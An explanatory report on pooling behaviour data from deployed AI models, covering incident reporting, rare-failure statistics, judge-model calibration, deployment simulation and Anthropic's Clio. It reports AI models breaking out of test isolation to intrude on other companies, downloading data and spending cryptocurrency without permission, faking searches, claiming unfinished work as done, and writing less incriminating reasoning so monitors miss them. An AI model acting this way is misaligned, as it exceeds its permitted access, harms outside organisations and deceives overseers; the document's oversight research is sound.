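# Pooling data on how deployed AI models behave, as shared safety infrastructure

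## What AI companies can see of their models in use, and what sharing would add

Shared safety telemetry means pooling data from several AI companies on how their models behave in use. Telemetry is data that a system automatically records about its own operation. For an AI model, it includes what users typed, what the model replied, what it did on a computer, and which exchanges an automatic check marked as worrying. The company that develops a model and offers it to others (the provider) can collect such data about its own model but not about a rival's, and outsiders mostly have to rely on the provider's account of what the data show.

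Under the proposal, providers and deployers, the organisations that run a provider's model in their own products or work, would combine counts, summaries or fingerprints of worrying events without exposing the conversations behind them. Pooling is meant to find failures so rare that a single company sees a handful of them or none, to catch misuse by people who move from one company's model to another's, and to notice distribution shifts, which are changes in what people use a model for that can alter how often it fails. As of late 2026 nobody is known to run a full system of this kind, though parts of one exist.

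### Who holds which data

When businesses use OpenAI's models through its programming interface, OpenAI by default keeps logs for up to 30 days to catch abuse. It tells customers that these logs can include prompts, responses and the results of automatic classifiers. Some customers get exceptions. The strictest is zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not keep prompts or responses after processing them.

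Many models now work as agents, carrying out a task in a long chain of steps. Each step that reaches outside the model, such as running a command or opening a file, is a tool call. OpenAI runs a further monitor for agents, which reviews their reasoning and actions after the fact and can stop a conversation. According to OpenAI's customer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, a flag means that somebody should look, but does not establish that anything went wrong. The monitor does not cover requests made through Chat Completions, one of the company's interfaces, so dividing the number of flags by all of OpenAI's traffic would give a rate that is too low.

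The deployer knows who its users are and what happened afterwards, such as whether the agent changed the right database or the customer complained. It may know less about what the model was doing. OpenAI can send it an alert, but the alert gives at most a category of concern and sometimes no reason.

Many firms use a model through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud and never deal with the model's provider. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has described copying a provider's software into accounts that the provider cannot enter, so the provider sees neither logs nor prompts. The terms now vary by model. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, but only the traffic flagged by classifiers for most OpenAI models. A separate setting lets AWS pass data to the provider, and some models require it. Microsoft runs its own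 classifiers over the OpenAI models on its cloud. A provider's count of its model's failures can therefore leave out those that occur on a cloud whose logs it cannot read.

Outside researchers, governments and rival companies usually have none of this data. Hannah Sheahan and Micah Carroll write in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), on OpenAI's research blog, that the most informative evidence about leading models is often available only to the companies that built them, and that those companies cannot share private user data with one another. The gap is even larger for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. When someone runs one on a private machine, nobody else, including the developer, receives a report of how it behaves.

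*OpenAI's Telemetry*, an essay on AI oversight, proposes making companies disclose what they already record. It sorts these records into logs (single events, such as a filter blocking a reply), traces (the path of one request through every step) and metrics (figures computed over many requests, such as the share of answers with invented facts). The records would give a regulator evidence of which safeguards operate in practice, rather than just which ones a company has promised, and of risks nobody anticipated before release. Disclosure would also cost little, since companies already collect the data. Open standards for recording telemetry could make systems comparable.

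The essay includes a small experiment that unintentionally supports its case. Its author asked an OpenAI model for the usage data the company held on them and got a detailed profile. Most of the profile did not match an export of the author's real chat history. For example, the model gave 24 active days, and the export showed 29. Asking the model is no substitute for access to the records. The proposal's weak point is comparability. Companies choose metrics to suit their own business, and two firms that share a file format may still define "hallucination rate" differently.

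### Counts and incident reports

Most of what the public knows about AI failures comes from incident reports, each of which describes one harmful or alarming event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public monitor of them. A typical entry, OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), describes the event, the harm and why it counts as an incident. Incident reports don't show how often AI was used without incident. Telemetry can supply that number, which makes it possible to calculate a failure rate.

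Suppose 40 people report that an AI assistant deleted files they had asked it to keep. If the assistant had handled 10,000 such jobs, it failed at least once in every 250, and the company should withdraw it immediately. If it had handled 10 billion, the reported failures come to one in 250 million, and the company might reasonably focus on other problems. The company could not tell from the reports alone which situation it was in. Now suppose 80 reports arrive the following month. The model may have become worse, the number of jobs may have doubled, or a newspaper story may have prompted people to report failures they used to ignore. The company can test the second explanation by counting jobs, and the third by running an automatic check on every job, whether or not anyone complains.

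Reports are better than counts at some things, especially explaining how a failure happened. US agencies published guidance in October 2026 that defines a "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, and a "near-miss", which creates a foreseeable risk of one. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, hopes that a body of such reports will reveal which failures recur, and which ones look alarming in tests but rarely lead to harm. Reports can realistically reveal which failures recur. Showing that a failure rarely leads to harm also requires knowing how often it occurs, and near-miss reports cover only the cases that somebody noticed and filed.

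### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models on hacking tasks that it meant to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models turned an internal software server into a message board, got online through it, and searched other companies' machines for solutions. The first message dates from May 12. An internal team saw some of the activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not learn of its significance. An alert exposed the whole affair on July 19, two months after OpenAI first had data on it.

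Fortune (2026) reported that the disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. It later found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. Meta disclosed a case of its own in early August, CTV News reported. In September Google confirmed that Gemini models had entered three companies' servers in May (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). According to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), Google had kept quiet about the intrusions for months until the *Wall Street Journal* reported them.

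Four companies had the same kind of failure within months of each other. Three of them had it in tests involving the same outside firm, Irregular, where the models had internet access that nobody intended. This is probably the best argument in the public record for sharing, but it supports sharing incident reports more than pooling counts. A short incident report from Google in May could have been enough to prompt the other companies to check their logs weeks earlier.

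The cases also arose in tests, so telemetry from customers alone would have missed them. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards for the evaluations, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails it uses for the public would have flagged the breach as unsafe. Anthropic likewise believes the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

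Other disclosures from OpenAI fit the pattern. By mid-October the company had listed 19 incidents, mostly from May or June, and had found or disclosed most of them months late (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model under test spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that nobody had given it. In a further episode, outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a dormant German wiki, and the company acknowledged only afterwards that it had not disclosed the matter (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026)).

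Any shared system would therefore have to cover training, testing and internal use as well as customer use. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from an AI governance think tank, recommends that mandatory incident reports have the same scope and also cover near-misses.

Anthropic's search also shows how much an incident rate depends on which runs are counted. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of one in 47,000. After finding a fourth, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and the logs of subordinate agents, and found no others of similar severity. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in 120 million. Both rates are correct, but the narrow set contains runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, while the first scan of the wide set picked out only 9.2 million transcripts, about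 2%, for closer review. The length of a run also matters, since the runs in the incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Two companies with identical models could report rates more than 2,500-fold apart because they counted different things.

### Four degrees of sharing

The least demanding way to share is for a company to count failures in its own traffic and publish the rate, without showing outsiders any conversations. This already happens. Sheahan and Carroll, for example, compared rates for 19 kinds of failure, estimated from at least about 200,000 real conversations per OpenAI model. A language model, called the judge, read and labeled the conversations. The company chooses the categories, the judge and when to publish, and outsiders can't repeat the count.

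A company can also answer questions that outside researchers put to its data. In late 2026 the clearest examples concern single episodes. Anthropic signed an agreement, initially for eight weeks, that gives the evaluation group METR wide access to transcripts and staff to investigate the four incidents, and METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI. These arrangements go deeper than a question and an answer, but they cover what has already gone wrong. (Anthropic Insights, which concerns ordinary use, belongs to the section on summarising private conversations.)

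Companies send fingerprints directly to one another. A fingerprint is a short code derived from a text, which lets a second company recognise a similar text without receiving the original. Online platforms have long used similar codes to detect known images of child abuse. Among AI developers the practice is partial at best, but the industry's own body, the Frontier Model Forum, has accepted the need for faster channels. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for timely notification of "the right sets of actors".

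Pooling counts would require the most from providers. Each would send a third party its number of failures and the totals needed to calculate failure rates. The third party could then compare companies and combine counts of events too rare for any one company to interpret. No such pool is known to exist.

Outsiders can partly estimate how models behave in use without access to companies' data. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024, and had recent OpenAI models write a new final reply to each. They compared the failure rates with those in real use, which required OpenAI's private data. For three recent models, the predictions were off by a factor of about three on average, which is good for such old data. They also ran 10,000 of the prompts through 15 models from four companies, a comparison that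 didn't require any company to share data. However, the prediction errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories closest to agents' work than for the rest. Public data is therefore the weakest substitute where agents are concerned, and the failures of summer 2026 were failures by agents.

Some researchers want to build public measurement infrastructure on similar lines. Independent groups would contribute simulated situations and AI judges to a common platform, test many companies' models in those situations, and publish the transcripts so that others could spot behaviour the original testers had missed or challenge a misleading test. Companies' own safety reports use methods that differ too much to compare, and a common platform would largely fix that. But someone would still have to count real use to find out how often the simulated situations occur.

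### Whether one large provider already has enough data

The main doubt about pooling is that the biggest companies may not need it. OpenAI's monitoring covers tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents, according to AiNews, and Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts. A failure that happens once in a million runs would appear about 480 times among that many transcripts. A large provider can therefore probably find rare failures of its own model without pooling, provided that its judge makes few mistakes, but smaller providers and most deployers cannot.

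The summer's cases do not contradict this, because they resulted from failures of coverage and attention. Forlini reports that OpenAI has since extended its misalignment monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluation runs. More data from other companies would not have filled that gap in coverage, though Anthropic did learn where to look from news of a rival's failure.

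Distribution shifts are a better reason to pool data. OpenAI researchers observe that some failures appear only when models are used in the full range of real situations, which no single company sees. When a failure becomes more common at one company, the cause could be a new version of the model or a new kind of user. A rise at five companies in the same week is more likely to come from a change in use, but only someone with figures from all five can see that pattern.

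With misuse, the size of a company's own records hardly matters. A provider that bans an account for trying to build malware can have records of a billion conversations and still not know that the same person continued with a competitor's model.

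## Measuring how often a rare failure happens

Before companies can pool failure counts, they have to agree on what a failure is, check enough conversations to find some, and allow for the mistakes of the judge model that checks them. All of this gets harder as the failure gets rarer. When a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a fairly accurate judge model can still raise a hundred false alarms for every real case it finds.

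### What counts as one event

OpenAI's own categories show how hard it is to settle on a definition. Sheahan and Carroll tracked 19. Eleven are kinds of content that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as help with violent crime, and the other eight are misconduct by the model, such as claiming to have finished work it did not do. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a companion paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues that OpenAI released at the same time, lists 20. It adds sexual content involving minors and signs that the model thinks it is in a test, and it leaves out biological risk. Total failure rates from the two documents would therefore measure different things, even though two researchers worked on both.

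A label can have a narrower definition than its wording suggests. In OpenAI's scheme, a model fabricates a fact only if it presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning (the working notes it writes before it replies) that the thing is not true, so honest mistakes do not count. A rival that used the same label for every false statement would report a far higher rate for an identical model, and one that could not read the reasoning could not apply OpenAI's definition at all.

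Access to models' reasoning varies even among the outsiders OpenAI invites to test them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, includes results from the evaluation group Apollo Research on how often Astra showed awareness of being tested. Apollo compared Astra with GPT-5.5 rather than the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol because it had no access to Sol's reasoning.

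Companies also forbid different things, so Sheahan and Carroll dropped OpenAI's categories when they compared four companies' models. Instead, they asked an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned. The ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, which looks for severe misconduct such as deception. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may detect a general tendency to behave safely, or that ordinary faults such as invented facts may drive both rankings. The second explanation seems more likely, because about two-thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages and 3% were a single greeting. If so, neither ranking is strong evidence about rare, severe failures.

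They also worried that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models, and repeated the comparison with a judge built on o3. Only five of 105 pairs of models changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this result does little to address the worry.

The measured failure rate also depends on the unit of counting. Williams and colleagues had their judges label only the last reply in each conversation, so failures in earlier replies did not count. A company that labelled whole conversations would find more failures in the same data. The gap could be very large for agents, because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls.

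A category that nobody thought to include causes a different problem. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its judge could score three things: whether the agent understood the customer's intent, whether it kept to the brand's voice, and whether it personalised the service. In 114 cases the judge's notes described a fault in confirming the order or tracking the cart. It scored 113 of them under brand voice. Had the company shared counts by category, everyone else would have concluded that the agent had a problem with its tone. (Machine-written summaries of groups of conversations can mislead in a similar way.)

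A usable shared definition would therefore need a written rule with borderline examples, a fixed unit, a statement of what the judge may read, and a version number. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones because policies, judges and data change. It also recently raised the number of misalignment categories it tracks in coding work from six to 11. Before exchanging counts, companies could run their judges on a common set of test conversations to check that they agree.

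### How many conversations are enough

Suppose a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, and a company reads n conversations chosen at random. Each conversation has a 1 − p chance of not containing the failure. The chance that none of them contains it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a company that reads 1 million has about a 10% chance of seeing it. Five companies that each read 1 million have a 39% chance between them. A 95% chance requires reading 30 million conversations.

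The 30 million comes from a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. When p is small, the chance of finding no failures in n conversations drops to 5% once n times p reaches about 3. So a company that reads n conversations and finds no failures can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n.

| Conversations read | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10-million failure | If none appears, the true rate is probably below |
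|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 1 in 330,000 |
| 5 million | 39% | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 30 million | 95% | 1 in 10 million |

A single observed failure gives only a rough estimate of how often that failure happens. One failure in 10 million conversations is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 400 million to one in 1.8 million.

Williams and colleagues used a stricter standard when they searched about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance. They assumed that their automated audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. To be confident of seeing a kind ten times, they needed it to appear about 20 times on average. Their detection threshold was therefore about one in 35,000 conversations, nearly seven times higher than the rule of three would give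 for the same sample.

The arithmetic is also valid only if the sample resembles the traffic a company cares about. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, coding agents, temporary chats and every conversation with an attached file. If a model fails only when it reads an attachment, 30 million conversations selected this way would contain no failures, and the rule of three would wrongly indicate that the failure is very rare.

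### When other companies' data help

The chance of seeing the failure rises from 10% to 39% only if all five companies' models have the same fault at the same rate. If only one model has it, the other four companies add 4 million conversations that cannot contain the failure. The chance of seeing it stays at 10%, and the pooled rate understates the faulty model's true rate by a factor of five.

Some faults occur in only one model. GPT-5.1, for example, used its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT across the GPT-5 releases they studied. Conversation data from Anthropic or Google would not have helped OpenAI find calculator hacking. Faults that several companies share probably have a common cause, such as similar training methods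 or, in the summer of 2026, the same outside testing firm.

A large provider can also read more of its own traffic. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that over five months and tens of millions of runs, OpenAI's monitor for these agents sent about 1,000 moderate alerts to human reviewers and raised none at the highest level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company now also monitors all outside use of Astra in which the model uses tools, and that this takes significant computing power. When a company checks all traffic of a given kind, sample size is no longer a concern for that traffic.

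A company can examine fewer conversations if it chooses them well. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsens are about twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. If a rare failure followed the same pattern, 15 million such conversations would contain about as many failures as 30 million random ones. The company would have to reweight the results, because a sample of unhappy users overstates the overall failure rate. The sample would also miss most failures that users do not notice. For very rare failures, Williams and colleagues similarly suggest oversampling risky cases and then correcting for the oversampling.

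Pooling samples probably makes most sense among deployers of the same model. Five firms that run the same version are exposed to the same faults, and few of them have 30 million conversations of their own. The provider could often count the failures for them, unless its contracts or a cloud company prevent it from seeing the logs.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

People cannot read 30 million conversations, so a judge model has to. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations it leaves unflagged. When failures are rare, specificity matters far more, because nearly every conversation is harmless and could be wrongly flagged.

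If the base rate of a failure, meaning the true share of conversations that contain it, is one in 100,000, a sample of 10 million conversations contains 100 failures. A judge with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of them. If its specificity is 99.9%, it also flags one in every 1,000 conversations without the failure, or about 10,000. Fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations contain the failure. A company that reported the flagged share as its failure rate would overstate the rate about a hundredfold.

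Medical researchers have long had this problem with imperfect tests, and Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for judge models. The derivation in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the fact that the judge's flags are a mixture of correct ones and false alarms:

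share flagged = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

Solving for the base rate gives the correction:

base rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the judge flags 0.1009% of conversations, and the formula returns the true rate of one in 100,000. To find the judge's sensitivity and specificity, people label a calibration set, a smaller sample of conversations that the judge also labels.

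But the company has to know the specificity almost perfectly. If the true figure is 99.9% and the company believes it is 99.91%, the formula counts about 1,000 false alarms as real failures, and the estimate is about 12 times too high. If the company believes it is 99.89%, the estimate is negative.

No realistic calibration set is large enough to prevent this. By the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use, estimating the base rate to within half its true value would take about 190 million labelled harmless conversations, 19 times as many as the sample contains. Even if the specificity were known exactly, the estimate would still be unreliable, because the number of flags typically varies by chance by about 100 from one sample of 10 million to the next, which is more than the 90 real cases.

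The correction works much better for common events. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge approves 30% of answers, and about 200 labelled cases are enough for an interval narrower than ten percentage points. That precision may be fine for comparing two models on a benchmark, but it is useless for measuring a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations.

Published attempts show how soon the method stops giving usable estimates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI peer review, tested a judge's specificity on 94 labelled pairs of items, and the judge got 91 right. The study set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the judge flagged fewer than 3.2% of pairs, since false alarms alone could account for that many. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) studied recommendations of items that are not in a catalogue, and its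 specificity estimate for one catalogue rested on three labelled examples. Three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue fell below zero.

If an automatic judge flags nothing, its results contain no information to correct. In one batch of 100 conversations that Zhang and colleagues studied, the automatic check passed every conversation, while human reviewers found 23 defects. The judge's errors only partly explain this gap. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the company had never connected the judge's quality scores to the check, which failed a conversation only for a crash or the breach of a fixed rule. This was one small company testing its agent with generated conversations, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But in a pool of failure counts, the company would have contributed a zero that nobody could have distinguished from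 a real one.

Sharing calibration data might be more useful than sharing counts. Confirmed examples of a rare failure are scarce, so a shared collection would let every company measure its judge's sensitivity better. But according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), companies can reuse one calibration across models only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on all of them. Lee and colleagues show that correcting for the judge's errors can still work when the calibration set differs from the real data in ways such as the share of failures, but not when the judge's error rates change. A judge calibrated on one company's chatbot could easily do worse on another's coding agent.

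### Checking the flags a second time

Companies can avoid most of the specificity problem by having people read the conversations the judge flags. In the example, that means reading about 10,090 conversations out of 10 million. If the reviewers classify them correctly, they find 90 real failures. Dividing by the judge's 90% sensitivity gives an estimate of 100 failures, or one in 100,000 conversations, with a margin of about 20% either way. The judge's false alarms no longer distort the estimate, though people still have to read them.

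A second judge model can reduce the number of flagged cases left to read. If it also has 90% sensitivity and dismisses 99% of the first judge's false alarms, 81 real cases and about 100 false ones remain. This assumes that the two judges make different mistakes. If both mistake a crime novelist's questions for a murder plan, the second judge won't remove that false alarm.

Reviewers should not see the judge's verdict before they decide. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed the verdict on its labelling form and acknowledges that this pulls people towards agreement.

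Second-stage review cannot recover failures that the judge missed. The ten it missed in the example are among nearly 10 million unflagged conversations, so people reading at random would find about one per million read. In practice, companies have to test sensitivity on invented or planted cases, which may be easier to spot than real ones. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents has a top severity level for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI says that only false positives and synthetic tests have triggered that level, so it has no known real cases there to test the monitor on.

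### OpenAI's estimates of mental-health crises

In October 2025 OpenAI published some of the best-known figures for rare events in AI use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers three kinds of distress:

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
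| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For every 100 million weekly users, 0.07% is 70,000 people, so the figures matter even though the percentages are small. They describe the state of users, not how well ChatGPT responded. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* uses "mental health" to cover whether the model produces forbidden content when a user may be having delusions, psychosis or mania. Williams and colleagues likewise count replies that reinforce or escalate such beliefs, and found 5.2 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4. A pool that accepted both kinds of figure under one heading would mix counts of users in crisis with counts of bad replies.

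Even the two suicide figures measure different things. The share of users counts people who showed explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change such numbers, and that catching a useful share of real cases means accepting some false positives. It did not publish the detector's error rates with the figures. A detector with 99.99% specificity wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, which would produce the whole 0.01% for psychosis and mania even if no user were ill. OpenAI may have corrected for this, but outsiders can't check, and nobody could responsibly combine the figure with another company's.

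Human review would help less than usual because experts disagree. When clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Companies that pooled such judgements would need a rule for settling disagreements. Otherwise, two panels could report different failure rates for the same replies.

OpenAI's before-and-after comparisons are probably more reliable than its estimates of how often failures happen. It estimated that an update cut unsatisfactory replies by 65% in conversations about severe mental illness and suicide, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. If the same judge scored both versions with the same error rates, the judge's false alarms would make the improvement look smaller than it was.

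### Predicting failure rates by replaying conversations

The counts so far come from models already in use, but OpenAI has also developed a way to estimate failure rates before release, called deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, deleted the last reply and had the new model write another. A judge labelled the new replies for each of the 20 categories, and the researchers used the share flagged in each category as the forecast. After release, the same judge labelled real replies so that they could check the forecast. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

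OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The simulation also correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a category of forbidden content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between releases. OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts were right in seven of those cases.

The simulation did less well against the simple forecast that a new model will fail exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was slightly worse. The researchers' main preregistered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat this forecast, and the data did not support it. The largest error was for calculator hacking, where the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and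 colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real product. They calculate that with a perfect replica, if engineers can build one, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

A good match can also hide the judge's mistakes, because the forecast and the count after release both rely on the same judge. If the judge overcounts a failure tenfold before and after release, the forecast will look excellent even though both numbers are ten times too high.

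Outsiders cannot replay private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of older chats, with five OpenAI models (o3 and four from the GPT-5 series). For 95% of the predictions, the real rate was within a factor of about 11 of the predicted one, so a prediction of 10 failures per 100,000 replies suggests a real rate between about 1 and 110. Because the categories' rates spanned a factor of about 10,000, this is precise enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to tell whether a model's failure rate has doubled. In the companion paper, predictions from WildChat about which of two models would do better were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

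Researchers can also use WildChat to find a fault that did not exist when people wrote the conversations. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on these old prompts at a rate similar to its rate in real use.

An outside auditor would lose little accuracy on average by not seeing the model's reasoning. For the misalignment categories, the mean error was 3.6-fold when the judge could read the reasoning and 4.0-fold when it could not. But for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents doubtful information as certain, the error roughly tripled without the reasoning.

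Sheahan and Carroll reported a 37-fold gap between the agentic categories, such as lying about tools, and the rest, but this figure cannot be on the same scale as the 3.6-fold average. Six of the eight misalignment categories are agentic, and an error factor is never below one, so a 37-fold gap on the same scale would have made the average far higher. Perhaps a few extreme errors dominate one calculation and not the other. The 37-fold figure therefore does not establish exactly how poorly WildChat predicts agents' failures.

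WildChat comes from people who used older OpenAI models, so it may predict OpenAI's failures better than other companies'. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to test how well public data predicts failures in their own traffic. This would be an easy first step towards shared measurement, since each company would need to publish only the size of its prediction errors, not any conversations.

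Replaying an agent's work is harder, because its next step depends on files and websites that have since changed. OpenAI has another model imitate the tools' responses. In a test on internal coding tasks, Williams and colleagues gave this model the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge asked to pick out the real run chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

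OpenAI used this method to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks. Its monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's reasoning more often showed awareness of being tested (9.6% of runs, against 2.8% for Sol), but the gap in severe flags remained when OpenAI excluded those runs. It is harder to rule out that the monitor missed a larger share of Astra's failures, because it relies on the model's reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things there. If the monitor's detection rate for Astra were about half its rate for Sol, that would explain the whole difference, and a smaller drop could explain part of it.

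The monitor flagged neither model at the highest severity level. By the rule of three, the true rate on such tasks is probably below one in 18,000 if the monitor catches every case, and below one in 9,000 if it catches half. Even at a rate just below one in 18,000, an agent would have dozens of such failures per million tasks.

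## Summarising private conversations without showing them to anyone

A company can count a failure only after somebody has defined it. Finding other failures and misuse requires looking through conversations without knowing what to expect, and there are far too many for people to read, even if users agreed to it. Anthropic's solution is a tool called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights. Claude reads the conversations, and analysts see only short descriptions of large groups of them. Other companies have similar tools, but outsiders know most about this one because the paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes its design and includes most of its prompts.

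### One conversation, step by step

Suppose Marta, who runs a bakery in Uppsala, asks Claude to check 60 invoices against her bank statement. Claude replies that they all match. Marta notices that it skipped the last 11, and Claude apologises.

Clio first has Claude answer a fixed set of questions about the conversation. Anthropic calls each question a facet. Some answers are a category or a score, and others are a sentence or two. In the written answers, Clio prompts Claude to leave out names, places and anything else that could identify someone. Asked what the assistant got wrong, Claude might write, without mentioning Marta, the bakery or Uppsala, that the assistant said it had checked every financial record but had skipped some.

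A small language model then turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for answers with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means uses the embeddings to sort the conversations into groups, or clusters. Marta's conversation might join others in which Claude said it had run tests or read a document when it had not.

Next, Clio drops every cluster that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts. It needs both minimums because one person might have had hundreds of similar conversations.

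For each remaining cluster, a larger Claude model reads 50 randomly sampled answers from the cluster and 50 similar answers from outside it. It writes a name and a two-sentence description that distinguish the cluster from its neighbours. Marta's cluster might be named "Claimed to have completed checks that were unfinished". A model then rates the description for privacy from 1 (could single out a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes clusters rated 1 or 2.

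An analyst sees each cluster's description, its size, and how its conversations break down by other facets, such as language. In 2024, a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

The choice of facet determines what the analyst can find. If the question had been "What task did the user want done?", Marta's conversation would have been put in a bookkeeping cluster, and the description would probably not have mentioned the skipped invoices.

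### Anthropic's tests in 2024

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics, in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic. On a second set covering 18 harmful topics, it assigned 84% correctly. The researchers attributed part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about harmful subjects, which also made the artificial conversations worse.

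To test privacy, the researchers had a model rate 5,000 real conversations at each stage. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the first summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The rating model correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples. The researchers created the private examples by adding made-up details, such as names and addresses, to harmless descriptions.

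Both results are about what users discuss. Safety monitoring often requires information about how the model behaved, which the 2024 accuracy tests did not cover. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing the old accuracy figures for facets that judge Claude's behaviour or users' emotions.

### Finding coordinated abuse

Clio has found misuse that no single conversation would reveal. In one case, it produced a large cluster of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt structure to get sexual role-play. A third investigation uncovered accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Several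 of these groups varied their text enough to evade a search for matching strings, but Clio still found them because it groups conversations by meaning.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had Claude rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, then looked for clusters where the ratings and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and conversations about combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They had often missed sexual content when the user asked for a translation. A list of such errors would be easy to share, since another company could test its own classifiers on the same kinds of request without seeing any of Anthropic's conversations.

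However, the version of Clio that Anthropic uses to enforce its rules has no minimum cluster size or privacy check, and authorised staff can trace its results back to accounts. The abuse cases are therefore weak evidence that the version fit for publication would detect the same abuse.

The publishable version is also poorly suited to detecting rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear two or three times in a sample of 250,000, and Clio would drop a cluster that small. If the minimum cluster size were 50 conversations, a failure would have to occur about once in 5,000 conversations to reach it, and every case would have to land in the same cluster.

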